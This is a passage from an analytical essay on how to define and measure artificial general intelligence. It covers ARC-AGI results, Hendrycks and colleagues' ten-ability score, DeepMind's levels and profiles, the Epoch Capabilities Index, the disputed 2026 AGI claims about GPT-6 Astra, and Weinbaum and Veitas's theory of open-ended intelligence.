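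GPT-6 Astra was therefore about twice as efficient as people in its use of actions but far less efficient in its use of money. Whether a system learns "as efficiently as a human", as the foundation's definition of AGI requires, depends on which resource is measured. Chollet's formula measures efficiency relative to information, and actions are a closer proxy for information than money is.

### The contest of 2026

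The foundation also runs an annual contest in which entries run without internet access, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Entrants must publish their code to win a prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation announced on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won on the second version by solving 91.25 per cent of the hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the 85 per cent threshold for the grand prize, which nobody had reached in 2024 or 2025. The company Tufa Labs won on the third version with 72.56 per cent, but nobody claimed that version's $700,000 grand prize.

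*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, a system built around an open language model. It scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model independently write and test programs that might produce the right grid, and another component revises their answers. For the games, each agent tries short sequences of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and ruled out. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, and found that the performance came from many design and training choices together.

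Results like these are weak evidence of general intelligence by the foundation's own reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a specially prepared system's score partly measures the intelligence of its designers, and the contest entries are such systems. But outsiders can inspect what went into the entries, which is an advantage over commercial models.

Faisal mentions another entry, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the second version's public leaderboard. Frieder's model has 176 billion parameters, over 2,000 times as many. If such a small model can solve a third of the puzzles, a fair part of the test probably depends on skill at this kind of puzzle rather than a broad ability to learn.

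### Have the goalposts moved?

In April 2026 the foundation released its data on human players and commented: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The foundation called this a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalization, but not AGI. People who already suspected that the test would change whenever a machine passed it could easily see this as confirmation.

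The foundation had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that because they have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that involve no chance, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended.

If learning simple games is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, it is consistent to treat a low score as evidence against AGI and a high score as inconclusive. In Turing's game, by contrast, passing was evidence of intelligence and failing was inconclusive. But a low ARC-AGI score is good evidence only if the test was fair. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent turned out to depend partly on a setup that discarded its reasoning, so the foundation was too confident in calling its data a receipt.

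The history of the second version suggests that the foundation doesn't make new tests simply because AI systems beat the old ones. The designers began work on that version in late 2021, when language models could solve almost none of the original puzzles, and the foundation announced it in the same post as o3's result. The third version was a larger change, but it tests more of the same definition of intelligence, because exploring and working out a goal are part of how people acquire skills.

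New versions are also needed because the first is saturated and no longer distinguishes between some recent models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models from June to November 2026 that all scored 98.5 per cent on it. Two of them, GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 95.0 and 89.2 per cent on the second version. On the third they scored 99.95 and 35 per cent, although differences in setup may account for some of that gap. The third version is now close to saturation for the best models, at least with the adapter.

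The charge is stronger against the series as a whole. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its target, the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, as "definitionally a moving target". If each test covers only part of the definition, no particular score can show that a system meets all of it, and the foundation can always find another part to test. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it sets no point at which testing is complete. A definition that equated intelligence with a benchmark score would at least set one. Because the foundation has kept Chollet's definition separate from its tests, passing them does little to establish that a system is intelligent by that definition.

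According to Faisal, the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, also say that ARC-AGI-4 is about open-ended innovation. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, the foundation said more tentatively that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. None of these sources describes the tasks or the scoring.

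A test of invention would be harder to defend as a continuation of the earlier tests. So far, the designers have kept only tasks that ordinary people could solve on the spot, and have used those people's results as the standard. Ten members of the public can show how many moves it takes to learn a game, but few of them are likely to invent something new in a 90-minute session. Someone would also have to judge whether an idea is new and good, and there may be no correct grid or winning position to check it against.

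## Scoring AI against lists of human abilities and tasks

The ARC-AGI tests focus on one ability, learning an unfamiliar puzzle or game. A machine could do this very well and still forget a conversation by the next day. Other researchers therefore start from a list of things people can do and check a machine against each item.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (breadth and depth) of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this with a score from 0 to 100 per cent, based on a theory that psychologists developed to describe people.

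The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after Raymond Cattell, who distinguished fluid from crystallized ability, and two later psychologists, John Horn and John Carroll. It rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores rise and fall together across many people. For example, if people who recall word lists well also tend to retell stories well, both tests probably draw on the same ability to remember. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the theory's three layers: general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

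One standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six, including smell, touch and bodily movement, because they want to measure the mind, not sensors or limbs. They rearrange the rest into ten areas worth 10 points each.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
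| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flight connections | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
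| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition is a list of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase questions in case a model has seen them. They accept the drawback that two graders may give the same system different scores.

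Each area divides further. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 of the induction points and the adaptation point. A typical adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule and are told only whether each choice was right or wrong.

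That single point out of 100 is the part of the list closest to ARC-AGI-3 and to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, so a system that had mastered only those puzzles would score at most 10 per cent.

### What the average conceals

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, more than doubling the total. It gained 7 points in reasoning, 6 each in mathematics and hearing, 4 in vision, 4 in reading and writing combined, 2 in working memory and 1 in knowledge. Its scores for speed and for retrieving memories did not change, and its score for storing new memories stayed at zero.

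An imaginary system with 5.7 points in every area would also score 57 per cent, but it could remember some of what its user told it yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues give the more extreme case of a system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory storage. It would score 90 per cent but have to relearn everything in each new conversation. They call this a form of amnesia and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

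One could also change the way of averaging. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, each between 0 and 1, a *generalised mean* is:

M = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores. With p = 1/2, GPT-5 falls to 49 per cent, while the hypothetical system with even scores stays at 57. As p approaches 0, the overall score of any system with a zero in one area falls to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the results for a range of values of p and gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent.

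The right value of p depends on how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, which would favour a low p. But people with severe memory loss can still be intelligent. Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he had an above-average IQ. A measure that scored him close to zero would be measuring how well someone can live and work independently, rather than intelligence.

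The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A program with no body but perfect scores in everything else would get 50 per cent for generality under that scheme, compared with 100 per cent under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

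It is hard to say how today's models would score. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* extends its method to later models, but it uses 17 separate benchmarks instead of the ten areas. The figure of 57 per cent describes a model from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

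### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, proposed by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, rates a system separately for breadth and performance instead of giving it a single total. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models could attempt many tasks but were not very good at any of them.

The performance levels compare a system with skilled adults. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. Higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, then the 99th, then outperforming everyone. "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, frontier language models rated as "Emerging AGI" and no public system rated as "Competent", based on evidence from 2025 and earlier.

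The levels scheme did not include a test for deciding which level a system has reached. In a later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to supply a procedure. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

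An examiner would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping them secret so that nobody could train on them. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting *cognitive profile* shows the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. It lists the ten figures separately, so a zero in any faculty remains visible.

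Burnell and colleagues think a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten (1/2 to the power of ten). The true share must be larger, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Hendrycks and colleagues also set a demanding standard, and say that their 100 per cent describes a highly proficient person, not everyone with a college degree.

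A profile also stops being informative once a system beats everyone in the sample, because a later system that is ten times better gets the same result. The procedure works well for testing whether machines have caught up with people, but poorly for measuring progress beyond that.

The procedure is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other abilities are public. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on the website Kaggle to build the missing tests.

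DeepMind's procedure and Hendrycks's definition could lead to different scores for the same chatbot's memory. A chatbot that saves notes after every conversation and searches them before it replies could easily answer a question about yesterday's shopping list. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness and makes a system look more general than it is. One of their examples is loading an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model cannot store anything for long. This takes a lot of computation and doesn't work for tasks that take weeks.

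Burnell and colleagues instead recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They care about what a system can do, not how it does it, and point out that outsiders often can't separate a commercial model from its other parts. They admit the odd implication that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test of memory, because a system that looks up historical dates on the internet is being tested on its ability to search. At a minimum, they require that the human volunteers get the same tools.

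### One scale from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines models' existing scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, without using theories of human ability. This is difficult because hardly any two models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy as new ones appear.

Epoch's solution comes from *item response theory*, which examiners use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Each model has an unknown ability, A, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is:

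score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. For example, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 2 should score 73 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. A model with an ability of 4 should score 95 per cent and 73 per cent. If the weaker model has taken only the easy benchmark and the stronger one only the hard benchmark, both will have scored 73 per cent, but the index still puts the stronger model two points ahead. This works only if enough other models have taken both benchmarks to show how much harder one is.

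Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026 (uncertainty range 159.0 to 164.9), and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the index doesn't establish which was better. In November, *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

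Unlike a percentage or a percentile, the index has no maximum score. It can keep distinguishing between better models as long as someone keeps writing harder benchmarks, which makes it the most scalable of these measures. But it also has no score that represents human ability, and a score of 174 means only that a model does better on this collection of benchmarks than one that scores 150.

A single number can summarise so many tests only because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. This looks like the pattern that led Spearman to *g*, but spending on training explains it more simply than a general machine intelligence that the index measures. Developers who spend more on training improve many skills at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models' capabilities correlated strongly with the amount of computation used in their initial training. Similarly,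 well-funded schools may have both better orchestras and better chemistry results, even though music and chemistry don't draw on one ability.

The common factor still helps with prediction. If a new model does well on ten benchmarks, it will probably do well on an eleventh of the same kind. This prediction is less reliable for anything the benchmarks leave out. A common factor also reflects only differences between models, so a weakness they all share doesn't affect it. If every model scored zero for storing new memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did, adding a memory test would leave the ranking unchanged.

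### September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads this as a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, rather than a report that Astra had passed a test. Brockman went further elsewhere, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

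Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". TechSpot reported that it was his second such announcement of the year. The first cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company (Fortune, 2026), but his September post didn't mention that test. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that Astra's ability to build such a company is hypothetical until somebody sees it happen.

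Huang has an obvious commercial interest in the answer. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips were used to train Astra. Aguilera Briones rightly notes that a commercial interest doesn't make a criterion false, but does make the criterion less suitable as a public standard. The larger problem here is that Huang gave no criterion to examine.

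The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, tried to fill the gap. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, while stressing that no test has general acceptance. The clearest direct result was the one on ARC-AGI-3, where the organisers themselves had said that a top score would not prove AGI. Astra also had results on many tests of computer-based work:

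| Benchmark | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

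For two older proposals, Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Other proposed abilities had no direct results for Astra. For example, its published scores come from work on a computer, so they don't show whether it could pass the coffee test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes this test as requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

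The AGI Society also separates Astra's achievements from those of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased and more capable model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society published its comparison. Even if correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together rather than what Astra can do alone.

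The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims like Huang's, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But on launch day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) had described the model as a genuine advance and was pleased that it built explicit models of the rules in the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach Marcus had recommended for years. The key question was how robust this ability would be. Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

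Marcus pointed to a different test, a list of ten tasks he drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage for a bet. Completing at least eight would count as strong evidence that a system is general. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he co-wrote Hendrycks's definition and several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The objection has some merit, since the tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, which very few well-educated adults could do. But Marcus and Brundage had agreed on the list long before Astra existed, and returning to Hendrycks's definition wouldn't have settled the argument, since nobody had published a score for Astra under it.

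OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that two Australian specialists, Toby Walsh and Rebecca Johnson, disputed OpenAI's claims, and that Johnson did so by appealing to this definition. A score of 41.4 per cent on a test of business automation is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most paid work, though it doesn't refute the claim by itself.

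Aguilera Briones had earlier tested a similar claim against the main types of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Aguilera Briones observes that such claims sound stronger because they combine a lenient standard, "many tasks", with a phrase from a demanding one. Under Hendrycks's definition, AI has to match the "well-educated adult" in all ten areas, so exceeding that person in six areas doesn't make up for a zero in another.

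### Do tests made for people work on machines?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts an assumption behind most of these lists, that a task which measures an ability in people measures the same ability in a machine. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't assume that their subjects think like adult humans either.

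One of Mitchell's cautionary tales is about Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions to which they didn't know the answers, the horse failed. Hans had been watching for tiny movements that questioners made without noticing when he reached the right number. Pfungst discovered this by changing the conditions, whereas more sums of the same kind would only have produced more correct answers.

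The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 give some support to Mitchell's doubts. Psychologists derived the ten areas from how abilities correlate in people. Someone with full marks in calculus is very likely to remember this morning's conversation, so an employer can infer something about a person's other abilities from a mathematics test. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, so its mathematics score didn't come with the other abilities that usually accompany one in people.

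Some tasks are also different for a machine than for a person. A person has to see letters to read them, while a language model receives text directly, in chunks often longer than a letter. Burnell and colleagues note that this makes reading easier in one way but causes trouble with spelling. They also warn that the format of a question can raise or lower a score, and that a model may perform very differently when it repeats a task.

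A system that lacks a single sense can lose points in several areas. GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it lost all 20 points for vision and hearing and another 8 for working memory. A blind professor would also lose the 10 points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that the professor was less intelligent. Examiners know to adapt a test for a person who lacks a sense, but it is much less clear what adaptation would be fair for a machine.

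Human tests are still useful as samples of work people want AI systems to do. If a system can't recall an address from earlier in the day, that is a limitation for anyone who wants it to, whatever the cause. Treating a test as a sign of some deeper ability is more doubtful. A good score on a short test may not mean that the system will succeed at tasks nobody has tried, because the evidence that such scores predict success at other tasks comes from people.

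### Is breadth enough?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks machines passed the threshold for generality years ago. Musser explains the argument in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, but doing this well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. Language is therefore a special task that makes all the others possible, and there is no end to what one can ask a model to do. Agüera y Arcas accepts that language doesn't play this role in people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. In language models, however, language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated.

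On this view, it doesn't matter that a machine's mechanisms are alien, and how well it performs is a separate question from how general it is. The comparison with Clever Hans becomes less convincing as the number of tasks grows, because a trick that might explain success at sums is unlikely to also explain success at translation, programming and games nobody had seen before.

Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the idea of AGI early, answers that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet still learn and reason much better. This is another form of Chollet's objection. More test results wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas is counting what a system can do, while Bach is asking how large it had to be and how much it had to read to do it.

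Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, objects on different grounds. After using Astra, he found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a demanding standard, because an AI that could do everything Goertzel can would already be more capable than most well-educated adults.

I find Agüera y Arcas persuasive about the word "general". A system that can attempt almost any task put into words is general in a way that Deep Blue never was, and insisting on human-like mechanisms would rule out by definition any intelligence that didn't resemble ours. But breadth across the tasks people have tried is weaker evidence about how a system would handle other tasks. Marcus's question about robustness concerns those other tasks, and answering it requires Pfungst's method of changing the conditions to see whether the performance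 survives.

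## Weinbaum and Veitas: intelligence as growing coordination

In every proposal so far, someone picks out a system and decides what counts as doing well. Hendrycks and colleagues choose ten abilities, for example, while Legg and Hutter use the rewards each environment provides. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), Weinbaum and Veitas, then at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, argue that a definition should start earlier, with how agents with goals come to exist. They locate intelligence in that process. A journal published a version of the paper in 2017.

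### What goal-directed definitions take for granted

Weinbaum and Veitas criticize Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, for making four assumptions. It assumes that the agent has a clear boundary, and that the environment already exists and follows its own rules, which the agent can discover but not change. It also assumes that the agent has a goal that makes some situations better than others, and that the agent starts out with general abilities, such as learning from what it observes and working out what to do.

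Weinbaum and Veitas accept that all this is sensible for practical purposes, but object that it leaves out how boundaries, goals and abilities form. Their earlier paper, *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014), starts from the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of infancy, in which a baby has only reflexes at first and by the age of two can imagine new ways to get what it wants. It also cites Robert Kegan, who thought that at each stage of development, something that used to be part of the self becomes something a person can consider from outside. On this account, the boundary between child and world moves as the child grows, and a test given at age two shows only the result of that process.

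Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) independently support the worry about boundaries in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They point out that whether the boundary around a person includes a stick they are holding depends on the activity, and that moving the boundary can change which behaviour is optimal. They argue that whether something has a goal, adapts or causes its own actions also depends on the observer's choices.

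One could reply that a definition doesn't have to explain how the thing it defines came about, just as doctors can define a fever without saying what causes it. Weinbaum and Veitas partly agree, since they distinguish what it means to be intelligent from what it means to become intelligent, and call their approach complementary. Their criticism is stronger if forming a problem itself takes intelligence. For example, a doctor might notice that several patients with unexplained illnesses live on one street and start to suspect the water. This counts as intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition if the environment rewards finding the contaminated well, but the definition can't cover cases where nobody, including the environment's designer, could have said beforehand what there was to find.

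### How individuals form

The alternative comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. He starts with *individuation*, the process by which a distinct thing comes into being, and regards the individual as a temporarily stable phase of that process. People usually start with individuals, such as a person, a company or a species, and then ask what happens to them.

Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate this with two people having an argument. As long as the argument continues, the situation is *metastable*, meaning it holds together for now but could still change a great deal. One of them may suddenly understand the other and change her mind, or they may discover that they disagree more deeply than they thought. Each wants to keep their own convictions and persuade the other, which drives the process. If they settle a point, the tension drops and they have a shared position to rely on next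 time. If the tension grows too strong, the argument may turn into a fight. Unsettled points remain a source of future change.

In a more extreme case, the two don't share a language, and one can't tell whether a strong hug is a sign of friendship or a threat. They have to work out what their signals mean as well as what to do. Weinbaum and Veitas think new systems always begin in a situation like this.

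They call the mechanism *transduction*. A structure makes some operations possible, an operation changes the structure, and the new structure makes different operations possible:

S₁ → O₁ → S₂ → O₂ → S₃ → …

Suppose two flatmates are arguing about how to spend a shared budget. Once they agree that the kitchen comes first (a structure), they can compare cookers (an operation). This gives them a shortlist (a new structure), which they can take to a shop. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves compare the process to a program that can rewrite its own code as it runs. The first steps may be quite random, but some structures and operations start to recur. When these keep each other within limits, a recognisable individual has formed.

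Weinbaum and Veitas say that nobody can predict the outcome by deduction or by generalising from earlier cases, because every incompatibility is unique. This seems too strong for their own example. Arguments about money resemble each other, and someone who has heard many can often guess how the next one will go. The claim is more plausible for the first appearance of a new kind of thing, such as a multicellular animal, because there were no earlier cases to learn from.

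### Layers and phases

Individuals at one level form groups that are the agents of the next level, as when cells form organisms or people form organisations. Weinbaum and Veitas call these levels strata, and think the same general process takes place in each, although the details differ enormously. Neurons, for example, don't resolve conflicts the way people or companies do.

Neighbouring layers also affect each other. In one of their examples, social pressure puts a person under stress, which affects the person's organs and eventually individual cells. A cell may then mutate and become cancerous. The cancer damages an organ, and the illness changes what the person can do in society.

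Within a layer, Weinbaum and Veitas describe a continuum from disorder to a stable identity. Almost any network has clusters whose members happen to affect each other more than they affect everyone else. At first, such a cluster has only a loose boundary and nothing keeps it together. It lasts only if its members tend to repeat their interactions. The continuum ends in *operational closure*, in which every process in the group depends on others in the group and supports others, so the group can maintain itself. In a remote village, for example, the baker needs the miller's flour, the miller needs the smith's repairs, and the smith needs bread.

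Weinbaum and Veitas borrow this idea from the *enactive* approach to cognition, which holds that a living thing makes sense of the world by judging what helps or threatens its continued existence. In their view, however, sense-making begins before there is a self to preserve, and the self is one of its products.

*Fluid identities* fall between the loose cluster and the closed system. The village might replace its smith with a travelling mechanic, and later its miller with a factory in the next valley. It stays a working whole at nearly every step, but after enough steps it may have little in common with the original village. Weinbaum and Veitas think most real individuals are like this, and that intelligence grows in such individuals because a system that only preserves itself has largely stopped developing.

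They also say that a group's individuality depends only on the relations between its parts, not on an outside observer. This is hard to reconcile with what Abel and colleagues say about boundaries. Even though the relations are real, someone has to choose which ones to trace. The village may end at the river if we trace trade, but it may include the farms on the other side if we trace marriage.

### Two ways to become coordinated

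Weinbaum and Veitas use *coordination* to mean that agents regulate each other's behaviour while remaining distinct. A crowd in which everyone acts independently is not yet a system, and they call this extreme "stupid". If everyone copies everyone else, the crowd can do no more than one of its members. Two appendices to the paper contain formulas, one for each side of this balance.

Agents can become coordinated by changing whom they interact with. Weinbaum and Veitas imagine a group of people who speak several languages. People soon stop approaching those they can't understand and talk more to those they can. Suppose someone is at first equally likely to approach either of two people but shares a language with only one of them. If each successful conversation doubles the odds of choosing the same partner again, then after three, they will choose that person eight times out of nine. The group's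 pattern of contact changes without anyone organising it. Similarly, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire together.

Agents can also change how they behave. For example, two people with no common language might point at things and settle on a few words that both understand. A stable pattern like this can develop only if each person affects the other, at least indirectly.

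The first mechanism can leave a group more divided. The room may split into a Spanish circle and a Polish circle, with easy conversation inside each and none between them. Coordination has then increased within the circles and decreased in the room as a whole. Weinbaum and Veitas could answer that the circles are now agents in a higher layer and can start to coordinate with each other, perhaps through somebody who speaks both languages. But the circles may also ignore each other.

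They think that values form in the same way as agents. For example, when several sellers in a large market offer the same product, prices may at first differ quite a lot from place to place. As news of the prices spreads, the differences shrink or disappear. Once a value is stable, a system can regulate it, as a body regulates its temperature, and the value starts to guide behaviour. At that point, the usual definitions of intelligence work well. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, Veitas (2019) therefore describes open-ended intelligence as the process from which intelligence emerges, including the goal-directed kind.

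The market example doesn't quite show this, because only the shared price emerges. Sellers want a high price and buyers a low one from the beginning. The two people arguing and the people looking for someone to talk to also start with goals. Of these examples, only the neurons plausibly start without any. Weinbaum and Veitas can reply that the agents in each layer acquired their goals when they formed out of the layer below. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends heavily on showing that parts without goals can produce a whole that has them. In 2015 they left simulating the process for future work.

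### The definition and how far it scales

Weinbaum and Veitas define open-ended intelligence as a process in which "a distributed population of interacting heterogeneous agents achieves progressively higher levels of coordination". The agents settle their differences locally, through mutual adjustment, and so form groups that exchange meaningful information and set themselves apart from their surroundings. Weinbaum and Veitas see such processes in evolution, brain development, lifelong learning, beehives, slime moulds and human organisations.

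They also say this kind of intelligence can, in theory, grow without limit. Whenever a layer produces enough individuals of a new kind, with enough variety among them, these individuals can become the material for another layer. Their examples of new kinds include species, mobile phones and the explanations that a new scientific theory makes possible.

Weinbaum and Veitas's definition applies easily to systems of any size. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a company counts as an agent only after someone specifies which signals go in and out. Weinbaum and Veitas can study the company, its departments and its employees together, and ask how the company came to act as one thing. This is an advantage for systems without an obvious boundary. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), the AI researcher Laurent Orseau asks how anyone can identify an AI as a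 single entity if it copies itself and spreads over many computers and robots.

The claim that new layers can always form depends on conditions that Weinbaum and Veitas's theory allows for but doesn't guarantee. Suppose a million agents form groups of ten, the groups form larger groups of ten, and so on. After six steps, only one group is left, with nothing to coordinate with. The process can continue only if the population grows, if agents belong to several groups at once, or if the system meets others from outside. Weinbaum and Veitas also note that simple combinations form more easily and quickly than complex ones, so one would expect each new layer to take longer than the last.

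More layers don't necessarily mean more intelligence. A ministry that adds three levels of management has more structure, and perhaps more coordination, but may make worse decisions. For a definition to scale fully, we must also still be able to use it to distinguish between systems as they grow, which requires a way to compare how coordinated they are.

### Does a universal goal cancel itself out?

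Weinbaum and Veitas reject one possible defence of goal-directed definitions, which is that a universal goal could cover all particular goals, just as Legg and Hutter's weighting covers all computable environments. They call the idea absurd because any sequence of actions that serves some of these goals will harm others.

They are right about a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose pressing the left button in one room earns a point and pressing the right button loses a point, while in a second room the reverse is true. An agent that presses left ten times in each room gains 10 points in the first and loses 10 in the second, for a total of zero. But an agent can also start with the left button and switch if it loses a point. It earns 10 points in the first room and 8 in the second, where it loses one point and then gains nine, for a total of 18. The goals don't cancel out, because the agent can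 learn from the reward which goal it currently has.

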